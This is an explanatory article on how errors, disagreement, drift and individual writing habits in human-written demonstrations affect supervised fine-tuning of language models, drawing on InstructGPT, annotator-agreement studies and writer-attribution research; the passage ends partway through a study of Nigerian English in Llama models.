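# Consistency, variation and error in human-written demonstrations for language models

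## What is a human-written demonstration, and what can go wrong with it?

A human-written demonstration is an example answer that a person writes for a language model to imitate. It responds to a prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, such as a question, an instruction, or a document with a request attached. Companies that build AI assistants buy these answers by the thousand, mostly from contractors, and use them in the first step in turning a general text predictor into something that answers questions. The writers make mistakes, differ in style and in what they consider a good answer, and change their habits over months of work, and all of this ends up in the training data.

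The text predictor that developers start from is called a base model. They train it on a vast body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Nothing in this training marks a question as something to answer. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which the base model Llama 3.1 405B received the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, an assistant built from the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which OpenAI's base model GPT-3 was asked what a list does in a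 short program. It produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, which is a likely continuation if the question comes from an exam paper.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability the base model gives to the demonstrations. The result is a tuned model.

### What the loss rewards

Call a prompt x and its demonstration y. Training adjusts the model so as to lower a number called the loss, which for N demonstrations is

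L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole demonstration after reading the prompt. (Some papers, among them *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), leave out the division by N, which does not move the minimum.) A model produces text one token at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

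Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning* explains that developers mask the prompt so that only the answer counts toward the training loss, and the model learns to write replies rather than user questions.

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" and the writer answers "Ten minutes for a firm yolk." If the model gives "firm" a probability of 0.25, with the rest spread over "hard", "solid" and "set", that token adds −ln 0.25, about 1.39, to the loss. If the model also gives "Ten" a probability of 0.25, that token adds the same amount. The loss doesn't distinguish between the choice of "firm", which is a matter of taste, and the choice of "Ten", which affects how the egg turns out. If the writer mistakenly types "Two" instead, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the loss for that token rises to 4.61. The push on the model's score for the token is proportional to one minus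 its probability, so it rises from 0.75 to 0.99. Because mistakes are often improbable tokens, training often pushes harder on them.

*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) derives the same property for a model that imitates another model's text. Every token of the teacher's answer receives the same positive credit, as if it were a gold standard. The algebra is the same when the teacher is a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, had already objected that likelihood training does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones and rewards a model for copying poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

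A demonstration of a hundred tokens contributes ten times as many terms to the training loss as one of ten tokens, so a wordy writer influences the trained model more than a terse one who answers the same number of prompts.

These problems don't make SFT a bad method, but a low loss is not the same as a good assistant. When Ouyang and colleagues trained on real human-written demonstrations for 16 passes, the loss on held-out demonstrations was already getting worse after the first pass, yet further passes improved the scores that people gave to the model's answers. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a different gap in reasoning tasks, where human solutions are often terse or unlike anything the model would write, and maximising their likelihood can lead the model to imitate them superficially or memorise them instead of learning to find solutions.

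### How a campaign runs

A campaign is an effort to collect demonstrations, usually in batches over weeks or months. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about six families of models, describes the usual order of work. The developer decides what behaviour it wants, chooses what to ask people for, recruits and trains them, and writes guidelines, the instructions that define a good answer. The developer then collects the demonstrations, often revises earlier decisions in light of them, and may filter them before training. During collection, a writer receives a prompt, answers it under the guidelines and submits the answer. In many campaigns, a reviewer checks the answer before it joins the finished batch.

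OpenAI's InstructGPT project is old by the standards of the field, but few companies have described their data collection so fully. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, though the final choice was subjective. The test did not directly measure whether candidates got facts right.

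Those who passed went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small to make that contact possible, but a small team also means that each person writes a larger share of the data. If all 40 wrote equally, each produced about 360 of the project's 14,378 demonstrations, including those kept back for validation. That is enough for one person's habits to be noticeable in the data.

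The writers, who were OpenAI contractors, also supplied 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts. OpenAI had them invent tasks because few people were sending instructions to GPT-3 at the time. Some of these prompts were templates, each with one instruction and several question-and-answer pairs. The researchers built several training examples from each template by using each pair in turn as the target and putting the others in the prompt. A wrong answer in a template is therefore the target in one training example and part of the prompt in others. The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens (about one sentence) for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

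Ouyang and colleagues revised their guidelines when they proved confusing or inconsistent, and as the team worked out what it wanted to measure. They had contractors prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A writer could therefore follow the first set of instructions faithfully and produce an answer that would rank low under the second. All 19 contractors who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, although contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons between answers.

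### What demonstrations do now

The first of InstructGPT's three training stages was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations. The second collected people's preferences among several answers and used them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts such preferences. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model generated its own answers, and training raised the probability of those that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and preferred the final model to the SFT model.

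That order is still used, but the proportions have changed. Lambert estimates that InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples, Tülu 3 about a million in 2024, and DeepSeek R1 more than 100,000 in 2025. He also sees computing effort shifting towards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer without human judgement. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, says that SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement.

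The first stage, SFT, teaches more than form, at least on the evidence of *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). This Amazon team ran SFT on nine million examples, followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning. The model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after SFT alone, and 88.3% after all the stages. The later stages improved other skills. For instance, one raised a benchmark score for following exact instructions from 63.8% to 77.8%. But Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human writing. Every example came from public datasets, several of which contain answers that other models wrote.

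It is hard to establish how much human writing is still used to train commercial models. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes modern training sets as millions of examples that mix human-written and synthetic text. Chalkidis found that Meta says most of its training data for Llama 3 was model-generated, and that the newest reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how they use human-collected data, or whether they use any. However, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the documentation for Claude 4 lists data from labelling services and paid contractors, which could include demonstrations, preference comparisons or both.

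Later training also lets developers repair some of what SFT got wrong. Manning's chapter advises them to improve the whole pipeline instead of perfecting one stage, since later stages can correct some noise, but not all of it. Whether a fault survives depends on what kind of fault it is.

### One prompt, several kinds of fault

In the egg example, one writer answers, "Six minutes for a runny yolk, ten for a firm one." Another writes, "Lower the egg into boiling water and take it out after six minutes if you like it runny, or ten if you like it firm." Both answers are good, so the variation is acceptable. A campaign that removed it would lose something useful, because users phrase requests in many ways and want different amounts of detail.

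Between-writer variation is a difference in style or quality that depends on who wrote the answer. For example, one contractor might open every reply with "Great question!" while another never writes more than a line. These habits become visible only when someone sorts the answers by writer. A habit that is harmless in each answer can still be unwelcome in a model that talks to millions of people.

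Demonstrations can also contain plain mistakes. Asked how long to boil an egg, a writer might answer, "Six to ten minutes, and a little less in the mountains, because water boils at a lower temperature there." The reason is true, but the advice is backwards, because cooler water cooks the egg more slowly. A hurried reviewer can miss this mistake because the answer is fluent and half right.

Drift is a change over time in how writers answer similar prompts within one campaign. In the first week, the egg question gets a one-sentence answer. Two months later, after the guidelines are revised to call for clear steps, a nearly identical question gets a numbered list. Both batches may be free of errors, and each may follow the guidelines in force at the time. But the prompts are undated, so the model receives two patterns for one kind of request, with nothing to indicate which replaced the other.

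People also disagree about the ideal answer. One writer would first ask whether the user wants the egg soft or hard. Another would just give both times. A third would add that pregnant women should be careful with runny yolks. Each choice is defensible, and the guidelines may not settle which is best. The instructions that OpenAI published from its final evaluations warn against long, rambling answers, recommend asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing, and tell contractors to avoid harm, but they leave hard trade-offs to the contractor's best judgement. Some readers would value the third writer's warning and others would consider it clutter, so the line between acceptable variation and a fault depends on whom one asks.

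### Random and systematic error

A model can learn very different things from two sets of demonstrations with the same error rate, depending on whether the errors are random or systematic. A random error is unrelated to other writers' mistakes, while a systematic error is one that many writers share or that recurs on one kind of prompt.

Suppose that in each of two campaigns, ten writers each answer the same 100 cooking questions, giving 1,000 demonstrations per campaign. In the first campaign, each writer gets ten questions wrong and no two writers miss the same question, so every question has nine right answers and one wrong one. In the second, all ten writers mistakenly believe that eggs cook faster in the mountains, and they get the same ten high-altitude questions wrong in the same way.

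| | Different mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong demonstrations | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Questions where the commonest answer is wrong | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Questions on which any two writers disagree | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the demonstrations. A model that reached this minimum in the first campaign would put 90% on the right answer to every question. It would make no mistakes if it always gave its most probable answer, but if it drew answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, a tenth would be wrong. In the second campaign, the model would be right on 90 questions and put 100% on the wrong answer to the other ten, and hiring ten more writers with the same belief would not change that.

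Scattered mistakes can also be easier to detect than a shared one. An audit, which checks a sample of finished demonstrations, would estimate a 10% error rate in both campaigns if the auditor knew the right answers. But comparing two writers' answers exposes only the scattered mistakes.

Random error does more harm in practice than this arithmetic suggests, because real campaigns seldom collect ten answers to one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues list as many demonstrations as prompts. With one answer per prompt, only other writers' answers to similar prompts can correct an error, and on a rare topic there may be none.

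Writers can make the same error without sharing a false belief, because a flaw in the guidelines reaches all of them. InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instructions, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility. They did not test this, and they thought the instructions had affected the model through preference comparisons and the reward model. Guidelines for demonstrations affect the training data more directly.

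## Do people agree on what an ideal answer is?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from preference comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Pairs of the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data made the same choice in 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, and this group agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier project on summarising Reddit posts, the researchers, who had written the instructions themselves, agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons.

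### What an agreement rate of 73% means

Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest amount possible:

κ = (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.45

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The second group's 77.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.55. Both kappas are approximate because the contractors ranked four to nine answers at once and, at least in the final evaluations, could mark ties, which changes how much agreement chance would produce.

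A kappa of 0.45 could arise in very different ways. Every comparison might have a better answer that each contractor picks 84% of the time, in which case two contractors would agree on about 73% of comparisons. Or everyone might agree on 45% of comparisons, while the other 55% are matters of taste on which any two people agree half the time. A majority vote of three contractors raises accuracy from 84% to about 93% if the disagreements are mistakes, but if they are differences in taste, the vote only reflects the tastes of whoever took part.

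People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of model-written answers, with "no preference" as a third option. Two students gave the same verdict 59% of the time, a kappa of 0.40. The students also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores into preferences. A student's direct verdict on a pair matched the one derived from their scores only 60% of the time. Most of the pairs that sharply divided students in one format did not in the other. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so stricter guidelines might have produced more agreement.

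Agreement can be lower still for explanations. Li, Alshomary and Muresan (2024), in *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?*, used conversations in which an expert explains a scientific topic to a college student. At each of 104 points in these conversations, three freelancers rated and ranked three possible replies, one by the expert and two by GPT-4. Their agreement score was 0.167. Li and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, for the ratings and Kendall's tau, which compares orderings, for the rankings, but they do not make clear which of the two this score is. It is low on either scale, though three people are a small sample, and two of them reached 0.42 on the rankings. The freelancers' comments, which criticized some replies as wordy and praised others for asking a thought-provoking question, suggest differences of taste.

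### Would two people write the same answer?

How often people agree when comparing answers is weak evidence of whether they agree on an ideal answer. Suppose a prompt has 20 equally good answers and each writer picks one at random. Two writers will produce the same answer 5% of the time. If they instead compare any of the 20 with an obviously wrong answer, they will agree every time, and if they compare two of the 20 with each other, they will agree about half the time. The agreement rate depends heavily on which answers people are given to compare, whereas writers have to come up with their own.

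In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's writing varies when they respond to the same input. They collected human texts from four tasks: translating a sentence, simplifying a sentence, writing a story from a prompt and continuing a conversation. For each input, they drew two texts at random and measured how much the two differed in vocabulary, grammar and meaning. Translations and simplifications varied little. Conversational replies varied most on all three measures, and many pairs had no words in common. Pairs of stories had similar grammar but differed in vocabulary and meaning almost as much as conversational replies did.

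Giulianelli and colleagues attribute this variation to people having different goals and to people expressing the same goal in different words. A translator's goal is nearly fixed, while someone replying to a friend might sympathise, joke or ask a question. Prompts to an assistant cover this whole range, so one campaign can contain some tasks on which writers give nearly the same answer and others on which their answers have little in common. The conversational figures probably overstate natural variation, because some people wrote several replies to the same conversation and could make them different on purpose.

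Specialists also give different answers to the same technical question. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts read each of 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer and filled in a questionnaire. At least two of the three chose the same option on 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but three people guessing at random among four options would do so 62.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34.

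The experts also wrote free-text answers, and GPT-5 scored how much each pair of answers overlapped. Overlap was high when they explained why a paper was relevant, and low when they listed its limitations or most important methods. The researchers who read the answers found few contradictions. The experts had mostly picked out different points, so their combined answers were more complete than any single answer.

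In the parallel case of peer review, *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how much two reviews of the same conference paper overlapped in the points they made. Among papers for which a detector flagged no review as model-written, the overlap was 9.0% for 2025 and 14.3% for 2027. The later figure may include reviews by people who took points from a language model and reworded them.

### Do physicians agree about medical answers?

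*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a health question met one written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, a lower rate than InstructGPT's, but much of their agreement could be due to chance. They passed 77% of answers, and two people who each passed 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

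Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians do not explain the splits. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from verdicts that would change on another day.

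Physicians had separately, as a group, sorted many of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Unsettled medicine may add little disagreement because physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree that an answer should admit the doubt. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer prompts would not remove most of it.

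Experts can mostly agree on content but disagree on tone. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts assessed 50 samples of model-written health counselling. They agreed moderately well on whether the samples were correct, but disagreed on their tone. About a quarter of the experts' 79 remarks were about tone and language, including complaints that the text was condescending, too direct or unsympathetic.

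### Where disagreements come from

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of preference comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least three judgements per pair. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises wide disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes.

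| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

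The columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes. Assigning causes also takes judgement, and the three researchers who did it had an agreement (kappa) of just under 0.6.

An invented medical example shows how such causes combine. A user writes, "I'm 58. Should I take an aspirin every day to protect my heart?" Aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, which can prevent a heart attack but also raises the risk of serious bleeding.

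The prompt omits whether the user has had a heart attack or a bleeding ulcer, or takes other medicines. One physician assumes the user is healthy and advises against aspirin, while another assumes the user is a heart patient and recommends it. Each may be right about the patient they have in mind. A third physician would ask for these details before answering.

Suppose the user adds that they have never had heart trouble or a bleed, but that heart attacks run in their family. Physicians may read the trials differently and so disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the risk for someone like this. Even those who accept the same figures may disagree because they have different values. One gives more weight to avoiding harm from a treatment, and another thinks the user should decide which risk to take.

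Physicians who agree on the facts and values may still write different answers. One might write two sentences, while another writes a page with numbers. "Don't start this on your own" sounds responsible to some readers and condescending to others. Some physicians would decline to give a personal recommendation and tell the user to see a doctor, while others would consider that useless to someone who can't get an appointment for months.

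Some verdicts have no such reason behind them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from those people construct on the spot and from "non-attitudes", where someone has no preference but answers because the task requires it. A physician who must choose between formats for the aspirin answer, but doesn't care whether it uses bullet points, adds an arbitrary answer to the data. Asking the same person again later can expose such answers, and the paper recommends excluding them or giving them less weight.

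### Average it, keep it or settle it

The standard practice is to treat disagreement as noise and take a majority vote. The best argument for this is that it can work, as it did in OpenAI's summarisation project. Single contractors matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three matched them 77% of the time. Voting should have raised the match rate to about 79% if every disagreement had been a mistake, and not at all if every one had been a difference in taste. Much of the disagreement in that project therefore behaved like noise.

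For the aspirin question, a developer who took this view would collect answers from several physicians and keep one that gives the most common recommendation. But that recommendation would partly depend on what the physicians assumed about the patient. If seven in ten picture a healthy user, the model learns to advise against aspirin, and a heart patient who asks the same question may get harmful advice. The method also needs several answers per prompt, which many campaigns don't collect.

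Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues the opposite, that disagreement is information worth keeping. Plank uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences that remain when annotators do their best, not those caused by inattention. If several answers are right, keeping only one discards information about the task. Plank writes about labels, but the argument is at least as strong for written answers, which can be right in many more ways. Discarding the variation also affects reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that those trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed.

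On this view the developer would keep all the aspirin answers, along with each physician's assumptions. An editor could combine them into one demonstration that explains when aspirin helps, when it is dangerous and where physicians differ, or the developer could train on several answers to the same prompt. The weakness is that this approach also keeps mistakes. Outdated advice looks like one more perspective, and Plank acknowledges that research has largely overlooked how to separate errors from real variation. A model that reproduces the full range of opinion may also give two identical patients opposite advice.

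Keeping the information also means recording who gave each answer. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how individuals would rate texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, using 147,648 ratings from 2,614 people. Giving the models an identifier for each person improved the predictions far more than giving them the person's age, gender, race and education. Neither the identifier nor the demographic details helped with people the models had not seen in training. A campaign therefore can't treat one physician's answer as the view of everyone with the same background.

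The remaining option is to settle disagreements in a written specification. Much of what writers disagree about, such as length, tone and when to refuse, is for the developer to decide, since a vote cannot establish the correct length of an answer. With a written rule, writers can apply the developer's decision consistently and outsiders can criticise it. For example, in the instructions for its final evaluations, OpenAI told contractors to prefer a much more helpful answer even if it was slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes domains such as medical advice.

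A specification for the aspirin question might tell writers to ask about past heart attacks, bleeding and other medicines, explain the trade-off in under 150 words, and leave the decision to the user and their doctor. That would remove most of the disagreement about length, refusal and missing context, but writers would still not apply the specification identically. The HealthBench physicians all used written criteria and still split on 22.5% of cases. Differences between the criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed.

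A specification gives a few people's judgement a lot of influence. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of the researchers who wrote the instructions as well as those of the contractors. If the people who write a rule on aspirin misread the trials and tell writers to recommend it, every careful writer will repeat the mistake. The developer can reasonably choose and enforce a rule on length and refusals, but where physicians dispute the evidence, it is safer to have writers report the dispute.

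## Do individual writers leave marks that a model picks up?

Guidelines can specify how long an answer should be or when to refuse, but writers keep their own habits of phrasing, emphasis and layout. One person's habits can matter even in a large dataset, because people don't all write equal amounts on every topic. A few people often write much of the data, and developers have good reason to send medical questions to writers who know medicine.

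*Aya Dataset* (2024) describes 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers that volunteers wrote or edited in 65 languages. The median language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages five or fewer people produced all the examples. One volunteer supplied all the Zulu examples and another all the Sindhi ones, so a model trained on this data cannot distinguish how people generally answer questions in Zulu from how that one volunteer does.

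Another volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, apparently without understanding what a prompt was. This person used part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer, with no instruction to continue the passage. One such example is harmless, but thousands train the model to continue text, which is the base-model behaviour SFT is supposed to change.

### When one writer covers one topic

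Suppose ten writers produce 300 demonstrations each. One of them, a nurse, answers all 300 medical prompts and nothing else, and ends every answer with "This is general information, not medical advice." The guidelines don't ask for this sentence, and no other writer uses it.

In the training data, the disclaimer follows every medical answer and no other answer. This could be because medical answers need a disclaimer or because the nurse likes disclaimers. Statisticians call this confounding, where two possible causes always occur together, so the data can't show which one matters. Both explanations predict a disclaimer after a question about chest pain, but they may differ on whether one follows a question about a dog eating grapes or how much water to take on a hike. The developer never decided what should happen in those cases, so the tuned model's behaviour will depend on how it happens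 to generalise.

The same problem can be written as a formula. Across the dataset, the probability of answer y to prompt x is a sum over the writers w:

p(y | x) = Σ p(w | x) · p(y | x, w)

Here p(w | x) is the probability that writer w handles a prompt like x, and p(y | x, w) is the probability that this writer gives answer y. For medical prompts, p(w | x) is 1 for the nurse and 0 for everyone else, so the model learns only the nurse's way of answering them.

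If the developer assigned prompts at random instead, and the nurse kept the habit, the disclaimer would end about 10% of answers on every topic, including cake recipes. But the model produces the disclaimer last, after it has read its own answer so far, and that text contains clues. Suppose the nurse opens 80% of answers with "Good question", while the other writers open 4% of theirs that way. Among training answers with that opening, the nurse's share is

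(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 0.69

A model that fits the data well will therefore add the disclaimer to 69% of the answers it opens with "Good question" and to only about 2% of the others. It has learned that the two habits go together, although nothing in the data identifies the nurse.

*EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) similarly describes each author as having one distribution over what to write about and another over how to express it. Any text an author writes mixes the two, so a model trained to imitate the author's style can also pick up their subjects, and may not write about what the user asked for.

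An artificial experiment shows how strongly a model can tie sentence form to topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the OLMo 2 model on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern, although all the patterns meant roughly "X is associated with Y". The instruction-tuned models completed 92–94% of pairs correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40–51% in a pattern from another type of fact. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the researchers found that the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time.

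Shaib and colleagues wrote these patterns with help from the language model Claude, so the experiment involves no real writer's habits. Its link between form and topic is also far stricter than in a real campaign. But a weaker link could arise wherever one person writes both the prompts and the answers on a topic. InstructGPT's contractors wrote the demonstrations and most of the training prompts.

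### Early evidence from question writers

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) is the classic study of real writers, and it predates companies' training of assistants on demonstrations. It examined three classification datasets, in which a model chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. Crowdworkers wrote the questions. For MNLI, a worker read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to classify the pair. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge, respectively.

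A writer's habits can give away the answers in textual entailment data. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) gives the example of a writer who consistently writes shorter sentences when they follow from the original than when they contradict it. A model could then score well by using sentence length. The researchers gave their 19 annotators regular feedback to discourage such patterns.

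Geva and colleagues ran three experiments with BERT, a small language model of the time. In the first, they added its writer's ID to each question. This raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the small gain on CommonsenseQA may have been chance (p = 0.12).

They then trained BERT to identify the writer of each example from the text alone, choosing among the five most prolific writers and "other". They scored it for each writer by F1, which combines the share of that writer's examples that BERT identified with the share of its attributions to that writer that were right, and has a maximum of 1. BERT scored 0.76–0.91 for the top five writers of CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 on MNLI.

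Finally, they tested BERT on writers absent from its training data and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. The last row of this table gives the results for groups of five less prolific writers.

| | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11,096 | 5,457 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 132 | 84 | 380 |
| Share written by the top five | 70% | 53% | 22% |
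| Accuracy without writer identifier | 53.6% | 52.2% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with writer identifier | 55.3% | 56.4% | 84.5% |
| Change in accuracy on five unseen writers, in points | −9.5 to +6.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

OpenBookQA gives the clearest result, with large drops in accuracy for all five groups. The CommonsenseQA figures varied so much between runs that most of them are uninformative. When the researchers held out a single prolific writer, accuracy fell in only about half the cases.

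A drop could also mean that the unseen writers' questions were harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training data, keeping its size constant. If the questions were simply hard, a few examples should have made little difference. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10–20 points in CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but hardly changed in MNLI. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the gains, but subject matter might, because a person who writes many questions may return to the same topics.

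In these datasets, a writer's habit was only a clue to the right option, and a model could ignore it and lose some accuracy. In SFT on demonstrations, the writer's text is the target, so the training loss rewards the model for reproducing the habit. MNLI is more reassuring, because models had less trouble there with writers they hadn't seen in training. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset is much larger and less concentrated among a few writers.

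### Habits that show only in bulk

To separate a writer's habits from the topic, several people must respond to the same items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used two datasets in which the same four people judged pairs of sentences and explained each judgement in writing. The judgements in one dataset were about whether one sentence follows from the other, and those in the second were about how closely two texts match in meaning. The explanations are human-written, but shorter and more constrained than most demonstrations.

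For the sentence-inference dataset, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of the four people had written an explanation. They represented each judgement and explanation as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and subtracted the part it shared with the sentences under discussion. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time on single explanations, against 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Averaging cancels what is specific to each item and leaves what the person does repeatedly, such as writing at length, hedging or using the first person. A reviewer reading one answer at a time could easily miss these habits.

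The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, on each person's explanations separately. They tested whether a classifier trained on the human texts would recognise the intended person in groups of model-written explanations. On the sentence-inference dataset, the classifier gave that person an average probability of 0.85 for Qwen3 and 0.91 for Llama 3.2. The same models without fine-tuning scored about 0.25, no better than chance. Each person had supplied hundreds of training examples, comparable to the 360 or so demonstrations from an average InstructGPT contractor.

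SFT can therefore copy one person's habits from a modest number of examples. But a campaign trains one model on everyone's work, without labels showing who wrote what. When Chen and colleagues trained a shared model on all four people's explanations, with an identifier for each person, the four styles were much less distinct in its output. Single outputs were also hard to attribute. When another language model was asked whose explanations an output most resembled, it chose the intended person only about 30% of the time on the sentence-inference dataset.

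### Did Nigerian English reach Llama 2?

Writers from one country may share habits, which are harder to dilute because new hires from that country are likely to have them too. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for traces of such shared habits in two generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Between the two releases, in March 2024, the data company Scale AI cut off Nigerian workers from Remotasks, its annotation platform. If Nigerians helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, only Llama 2's chat model should have moved towards Nigerian English.

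Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer two standard sets of prompts, and counted every pair of neighbouring words in the answers. The comparison texts were about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and a sample of US English with several million words. To compare two sets of word-pair frequencies, P and Q, Chooi used the Jensen-Shannon distance:

d(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ), where M = (P + Q)/2

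The distance is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the texts share no word pairs. Subtracting a model's distance to Nigerian English from its distance to US English shows which variety the model resembles more, and a larger result means a stronger lean towards Nigerian English.

| | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | US minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
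| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models lean equally towards Nigerian English. From the base model to the chat model, the lean grew by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. The difference between these two changes, 0.0049, is the "difference-in-differences" estimate, which cancels out whatever affects both generations equally.

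These shifts are small, and they are "towards" only in a relative sense, because both chat models ended up further from both kinds of English than their base models were. Llama 2's base model already leaned towards Nigerian English, and that lean grew only because the chat model moved 0.0033 away from Nigerian English and 0.0066 away from US English.

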